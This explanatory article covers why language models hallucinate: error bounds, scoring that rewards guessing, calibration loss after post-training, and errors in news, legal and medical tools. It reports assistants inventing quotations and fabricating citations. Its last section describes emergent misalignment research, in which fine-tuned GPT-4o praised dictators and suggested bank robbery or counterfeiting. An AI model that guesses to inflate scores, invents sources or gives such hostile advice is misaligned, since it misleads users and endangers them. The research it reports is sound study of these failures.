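One explanation is that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as a classifier that labels a statement true when its probability exceeds a cutoff. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many false statements.

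To make this precise, let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones, with $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of statements in each. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates is in $\mathcal{E}$. Half of the statements in the classification test come from the same source as the training text, which the theorem assumes to be entirely true. The other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. The cutoff is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues proved that

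$$\mathrm{err}\;\geq\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often the model generates statements that the classifier labels valid and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

The bound follows from the two ways the classifier can go wrong:

- If it labels a false statement valid, the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. A model that makes this mistake on a fifth of all false statements must therefore generate them more than a fifth of the time.
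- If it labels a true statement invalid, the model gives that statement a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Suppose such statements make up a fifth of the source text. Apart from the difference $\delta$, the model must then generate statements below the cutoff at least a fifth of the time. True statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this output, so the rest must be false.

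The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test. As an invented example, suppose the classifier gets 10 percent of test statements wrong, there are 364 false statements for every true one, and $\delta$ is 0.01. Then at least $0.20-0.003-0.01$, or about 19 percent, of the statements the model generates will be false.

A model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting only true documents from its training text. Neither model contradicts the theorem, because each produces a few safe outputs much more often than the source does, which makes $\delta$ large. If a model generates the statements above the cutoff too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions. Pretraining therefore tends to make $\delta$ small, and the errors are a side effect of predicting text well.

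### The birthday example

The argument applies most clearly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new. By that estimate, about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.

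A model that imitates the source will still name a date for these people, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. We should therefore expect errors on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. These errors involve birthdays that never appeared. The model may have memorized the birthdays that appeared once, and we use those only to estimate how many never appeared.

The exact theorem has correction terms. With probability of at least 99 percent,

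$$\mathrm{err}\;\geq\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them containing a fact that appears once. With sr at 20 percent and 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate is 18 percent minus $\delta$. With one million examples it is only about 8 percent minus $\delta$, so the simple rule suits very large collections best.

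The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the other answers. It assumes, too, that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that real conditions, such as false statements in the text, would usually raise the error rate. But a pattern in the facts could lower it. For example, a surname may suggest a person's country of birth, so a model can often guess the country correctly even if the training text didn't state it.

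The argument does not explain errors about facts that appear often in the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), who proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors. Their example is the titles of published articles, which usually appear in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store all the titles along with everything else.

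A model can also be badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

### Errors about facts the model has learned

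Models can also make errors when they have learned all the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, given that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may choose Einstein because text about relativity often mentions him.

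Across 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent for eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. When a model got a question wrong, it often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately. A second test used everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models tested got 3.6 to 36 percent of these wrong.

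Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that were more frequent in pretraining. The answers to the separate questions are good evidence that missing knowledge was not the only problem, but the experiment did not vary the pretraining text, so it cannot confirm that frequency was the cause. The researchers also designed the questions to produce errors, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. The results are compatible with the theorem, which gives a minimum error rate and does not rule out other causes.

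### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

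Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. Model A responds with "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. If the test counts only correct answers, Model B scores 70 and Model A scores 60, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will release the one that makes 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

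$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score of a guess is above zero exactly when $p$, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold $t$. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times3$, or −0.6 points, so the model scores higher by answering "I don't know."

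| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With the threshold at 0.75, Model B's score falls from 70 to −20, while Model A keeps its 60 points. Some school and university entrance exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold added to the main benchmarks, because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test if it conflicted with the scores that decide rankings.

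This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. Benchmark scores affect a model only through the developer's decisions, and developers can already train a model to admit ignorance if they accept lower scores. The argument applies more directly when right-or-wrong scoring is the training reward, as it often is in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

### Confidence before and after post-training

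A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in group $m$, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 90 percent confident in each answer but gets 70 percent right, its calibration error is 20 percentage points.

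This differs from $\delta$, which compares how often the model and its source make certain statements. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question has a large $\delta$ but is not overconfident. Post-training may have to increase $\delta$ to reduce hallucinations, but it can do so without making the model overconfident.

Many base models are well calibrated and become less so in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested the post-trained versions both with the base models' plain prompt and in the usual chat format. The table gives the calibration errors in percentage points.

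| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The average calibration error rose by 15.8 points, of which post-training accounted for 13.1 and the chat format for the rest. The models' confidence therefore became a less reliable guide to which answers were correct, even though their accuracy improved by about 5 points in the same comparison.

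The researchers also showed each model a possible answer, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency. Sycophancy would instead make a model more confident in the user's answer. However, the researchers inserted all four options in turn as the model's reply, so the model would not have chosen many of its "own" answers.

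Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found a similar loss of calibration when models wrote short answers to trivia questions. For OLMo 2 7B, the calibration error was 16.3 points after supervised fine-tuning, 19.6 after direct preference optimization and 21.2 after reinforcement learning with rewards based on a program's check of whether each answer is right. All three versions were less well calibrated than the base model.

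Tan and colleagues then used the base model's probabilities for the finished model's answers as confidence scores, which cut the error from 21.2 to 2.7 points. A linear transformation of the finished model's own last-layer activations worked almost as well, reducing the error to 3.1 points, so post-training had not erased the information needed for good calibration. But base models' scores are not reliable for every kind of question. On a harder set, the error was still 23 points with the base model's scores, compared with 44 without them.

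### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with this kind of reward. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88 to over 98 percent. Its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 31 to 36 points, even though training improved the model's reasoning.

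One explanation for confident errors is that the reward used in training does nothing to discourage certainty. A model can earn the maximum reward for a problem by putting all its probability on one correct solution, although a mixture of several correct solutions would earn just as much. A model that becomes nearly certain on training problems may stay that way on new problems that it gets wrong.

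Changing the rewards used in this training can reduce overconfidence. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer, and rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately. This reduced Qwen3 8B's calibration error from 43.5 to 12.8 points, while accuracy improved about as much as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Earlier methods that combined the two goals in one reward improved calibration but lost some accuracy.

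Supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and its average calibration error across seven tasks fell from 16.3 to 3.4 points. Preference optimization and more reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable. They reason that supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, while the other methods teach it to favour answers that earn a reward.

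This result seems to conflict with the one for OLMo 2, but the training data was very different. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, and their training data included examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were correct. General instruction data may contain few such examples. So whether supervised fine-tuning harms calibration probably depends on the training examples.

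Outsiders cannot easily check whether the largest commercial models have the same problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI had published calibration figures for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

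### How often current models hallucinate

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis. Its main index rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones, and does not change when a model admits it doesn't know. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In the company's newest results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. The company has since revised the test, so the scores may not be fully comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to account for such a large improvement.

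The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. It measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in November 2026, 4.2 percent, among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. Since it failed to answer at most 55 percent of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3 percent of the whole test.

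Other models guess much more often. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026) listed these rates from the same test: 28 percent for GLM-5.2, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5, 86 percent for GPT-5.5 and 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such large differences between capable models suggest that how often a model guesses depends heavily on training choices.

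A low rate does not show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in an earlier set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis. A model can get a rate this low by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, however many there are. A model that knows a lot can also have a high rate. If the index still equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12 percent of all questions wrongly and declines about 9 percent, so it guesses on more than half of the questions it does not get right.

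These questions are deliberately difficult, so models should make fewer errors on everyday ones, but they still make some on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This test is stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a model with a 99 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has only a 37 percent chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row.

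## Errors in search, legal and medical tools

Products for news, law and medicine often retrieve documents for the model to work from. This prevents many invented facts, but the answer may still misstate a document or cite one that does not support it.

When someone asks a search assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays, the search may return a page from 2019. The model may overlook the word "except" on the right page, or answer from memory and link to a page that does not mention opening hours. It can also add details that no page contains.

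With invented figures, suppose that a model gets 40 percent of questions wrong from memory. With retrieval, the search finds the right document for 80 percent of questions, and the model gets 5 percent of those wrong. For the rest, it falls back on memory. The overall error rate is

$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.40=0.12$$

Retrieval has cut the error rate from 40 to 12 percent, and two-thirds of the remaining errors come from failed searches. The rate would be higher if those searches returned misleading documents, because the model might then give wrong answers to questions it could have answered from memory.

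### News answers and their sources

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Each question included a request to use the reporting of the organisation asking it where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, and according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part, they did not know which assistant had written each one.

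The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent. These included claims that the cited source did not support, answers without any source, and references that nobody could check.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
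| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants differed much less in accuracy than in sourcing. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers, so Gemini did badly overall mainly because of its sourcing. Good sourcing did not guarantee accuracy, since Perplexity and Copilot had the fewest sourcing problems but were about as inaccurate as the others.

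Many of the factual errors were outdated claims. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, weeks after his death, and linked the claim to a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date he died. When asked about bird flu, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article to say that a vaccine trial was under way. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, such as the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, and best on stable facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

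The assistants also invented quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12 percent had significant problems with them. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity cited real BBC articles but attributed words to the city council that did not appear in those articles. It also rewrote a union leader's statement but kept the quotation marks. Readers who saw the link would have had good reason to think the quotation was genuine.

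These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because an assistant asked for one organisation's reporting has fewer sources it can use well. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but the journalists could still have judged all of them strictly.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's own data, 51 percent of 362 answers had a significant problem in the first round and 37 percent of 237 did in the second, a fall that chance is unlikely to explain. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the first round used paid or business versions of three assistants and the second used free ones.

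The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 percent of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier.

Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested assistants with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the assistants mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested five models for ten weeks, and *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (Disrupts, 2026) reports persistent errors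 about civic facts that change over time. Newer assistants may therefore reject known falsehoods well but still give outdated answers about current rules.

### From invented cases to misused ones

In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The next year, Dahl and colleagues at Stanford and Yale published a study in which they asked general chatbots specific questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. GPT-4 answered falsely 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent.

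Legal research companies sell tools that retrieve decisions from a database before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues, in which these tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. The Stanford-led team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated 43 percent of the time on the same questions, which makes it a fairer comparison than the earlier 58 percent, which came from different questions. Retrieval seems to have helped, but in the worst tool it removed less than a quarter of the errors.

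Companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. More recent models make errors that are harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey. Even the best models sometimes conceded points they did not need to, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

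Each kind of error needs a different check. The table follows Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records.

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the decision | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
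| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Software can check almost instantly whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project's free tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its database, but it cannot determine whether a decision supports the argument. A legal tool that retrieves only real cases would pass such a citation check every time but could still misstate the law.

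### How many court filings contain invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

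The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and considers the total small given how widely people use AI.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so more than 200 of the earlier cases must have entered the database after that. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

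Charlotin also generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Courts can spot an invented case more easily than a subtle misreading, so the total could fall even if misreadings became more common.

Some entries in the database name legal research products. In late April 2026, American courts imposed penalties of about $1,000 to $2,500 in three cases where lawyers had cited nonexistent decisions. The database lists the tool as CoCounsel in one case and as a LexisNexis product in the other two. These entries do not record which feature the lawyer used or whether that feature had searched for cases, so they are weak evidence about how often the products fail.

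Arbitrators and judges have also failed to catch invented cases. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order, and the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI.

A lawyer may cite a case made up by AI without having set out to use a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

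### Missing advice in medicine

In medicine, a correct answer can be dangerous if it leaves out something important. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured both harmful and missing advice. They based 100 cases on written questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients, and changed the details to protect privacy.

The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant that recommending it was an error of commission. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

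The latest version of the study, with tests from May and June 2026, compares 20 language models with four clinical tools that use retrieval. The best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9 percent of cases and the worst in 24.6 percent. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. The comparison with doing nothing matters because some patients wait a long time to see a specialist.

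More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. To take both kinds of error into account, Wu and colleagues combined precision $P$, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall $R$, the share of necessary actions that the answer includes:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They gave more weight to errors that could cause more harm. In an unweighted example with invented numbers, a patient needs 15 actions, and a model recommends ten, nine of which are appropriate. Precision is 0.90 (9/10), recall is 0.60 (9/15), and the combined score is 0.72. A doctor who reads the ten recommendations will find only one mistake, because the list omits the other six actions the patient needs.

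The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error. Retrieval may not be the only reason, since these products probably also have system prompts written for medical advice. When the researchers prompted the systems for complete recommendations, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse. All the systems did worse when the researchers added details that should not have changed the advice, though the clinical tools were less affected.

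A model's test results do not always carry over to the product people use. The researchers tested some clinical products by hand on about a tenth of the benchmark. Wherever they could compare the two methods, the product scored lower in the hand tests than in automated tests through its programming interface. They ran the two sets of tests at slightly different times, so updates may explain part of the difference.

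In a randomised trial, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could not use AI, for two they had access to GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource. They scored higher with access to AI than without it, but lower than leading models working alone. On average, those who used the assistant exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it, and many left out appropriate suggestions it had made. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's.

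The models' higher scores do not establish that they are better doctors. A complete written list scores higher, but a physician may leave routine counselling or follow-up unstated, and the automatic grader often counted an implied action as missing. The researchers also built the list of possible actions from the suggestions of eight language models, so the list may favour the kinds of advice that models tend to write. But the same physicians did better with AI than without it under the same scoring rules, so the evidence that AI helps physicians is more convincing than the evidence that models outperform them.

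Patients ask different questions than doctors do and may have no doctor to check the answer. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5 to 13 percent of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe. These rates can't be compared with NOHARM's, which are based on questions written by doctors and include a detailed count of missing advice.

### Bias and error in the same answer

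Some medical answers are false because they are biased. An older formula for kidney function multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black, which would have raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or below, so the adjustment could delay a transplant. Experts removed race from the formula in 2021.

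Two years later, Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine medical questions, including some about kidney function and lung capacity, five times each. All four sometimes gave answers based on discredited ideas about race. Older papers and textbooks contain these ideas, so the models probably learned them in pretraining. Such an answer is wrong, and it is also discriminatory because it makes one group's illness look milder.

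Later studies have mostly tested decisions about patients instead of these formulas. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) mentions a 2024 study that found racial and gender bias in GPT-4's diagnoses and care plans for invented patients. It mainly describes a 2026 study by Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which used emergency records from two American hospitals.

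Jarrett and colleagues paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked several models which patient to treat first. Given neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who would get worse much more than half the time. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons.

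The model switched away from a patient in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons when the patient was described as a frequent visitor to the emergency department, and in up to 9.5 percent when the description included a history of psychiatric emergencies. Details about race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful change. This last result is encouraging, but it does not show whether current models still repeat the old formulas, since a model could rank patients fairly and still give a wrong answer about kidney function.

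The experiment added details only to the patient who later got worse, so any detail that lowered a patient's priority would produce an error. A history of frequent visits might also be useful information in some cases. The best evidence that stigma matters is that stigmatising wording caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes than neutral wording of the same idea. The medical facts were the same, so a hospital could reduce some of these errors by changing how staff write records, without changing the model.

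Bias and error also overlap outside medicine. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references. These disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars. Models may be more likely to put these names in false citations because the names appeared often in citations in the training data, although the study did not test that explanation.

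### Sentences that nobody spoke

Transcription software can have a similar flaw. OpenAI's Whisper is a speech model, not a chatbot, but it also writes one token at a time. It estimates

$$P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},a)$$

where $x_i$ is the next token of the transcript and $a$ is the recording. When someone speaks clearly, the sound largely determines the next word. During a silence, the sound gives little information, so the result depends more on which words usually follow one another in the training data.

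Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1 percent of the Whisper transcripts they examined contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38 percent of these additions could do harm, for example by introducing violence or false personal details. Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7 percent of their recordings and 1.2 percent of a comparison group's.

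People with aphasia often pause for longer, and the researchers found more invented text when silence made up a larger share of the recording. This fits the explanation above, though they did not run an experiment that varied the length of the pauses. A model that handles silence badly would work less well for people with this disability, even without any prejudice against them.

An invented sentence in a transcript is especially hard to catch for a reader without the recording. A doctor can recognise an impossible drug dose but may have no reason to doubt a false remark about the patient's family.

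### When people catch the errors

Companies often rely on users to check an answer, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Links can therefore make an answer look reliable without helping many people find its errors.

A confident tone may discourage users from checking an answer. In the news test, Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on a space station instead of the planned eight days. The assistants refused 0.5 percent of the questions in that test, down from 3 percent in the BBC's first round, so users seldom received an obvious sign that the assistant could not answer. More than a third of British adults in a BBC survey said they completely trusted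 AI to summarise information accurately.

Better tools can also make people less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gives 1,000 answers and 100 contain an error. A lawyer who checks 90 percent of the answers and catches every error in them misses ten. A better tool makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, but the lawyer now trusts it and checks only 20 percent, so 16 errors get through. Wu and colleagues warn of this tendency, called automation bias, in medicine, although in their trial physicians more often ignored good advice than gained from all of it.

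People can also misunderstand what a tool has already checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed a legal AI product was connected to the Westlaw database and verified its own citations. The product did neither in the way the lawyer thought, and nonexistent legal authorities appeared in eight filings. A clear notice in the product might have helped more than a more accurate model.

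A quick correction may miss the real problem. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations and false statements of law in the other side's brief. The next day, the lawyer responsible filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the same false account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

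The defendants caught both versions, which suggests courts have an advantage over many other places where people use AI. An opposing lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes and can usually look up the cited decisions. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom has no opponent to check the reply. Scientific publishing has reviewers, but Yin found that preprint screening and journal publication caught only a fraction of the invented references.

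A second model can also check the first model's work. In Wu and colleagues' tests, teams with models from different companies gave safer advice than a single company's model reviewing its own work, probably because their errors overlapped less. But the teams improved on the best single model only when a strong model reviewed the answer last, and a badly arranged team could do worse than one model alone.

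## Harms first introduced after pretraining

Some harms would not appear in any test of the base model because they come from something added later, such as fine-tuning examples, a new system prompt, a product feature or a decision to make several models work together. A model can also form a new stereotype while in use, as the hiring game with invented groups showed. Of these changes, only fine-tuning alters the model's weights, so an audit of the model alone can miss harms that come from the others.

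### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The resulting model also praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task had made the model behave harmfully in general.

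*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course, so the code itself was not the cause. The cause was probably what the answers implied about the assistant, since a helpful assistant could write flawed code for a teacher's demonstration but would not put the same flaw into someone's program without warning.

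Training on bad advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on good advice did not change in this way. In mixes of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

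### Did pretraining already teach the hostility?

Fine-tuning may bring out a hostile character that the model had already learned to imitate from the many villains in its pretraining text. Someone who compared tests from before and after fine-tuning would still classify the hostile answers as created by fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character with a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates a model's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

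Before any harmful training, Nadaf compared the activations of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on prompts that described the speaker as reckless with those on prompts that described the speaker as cautious. Removing the resulting pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

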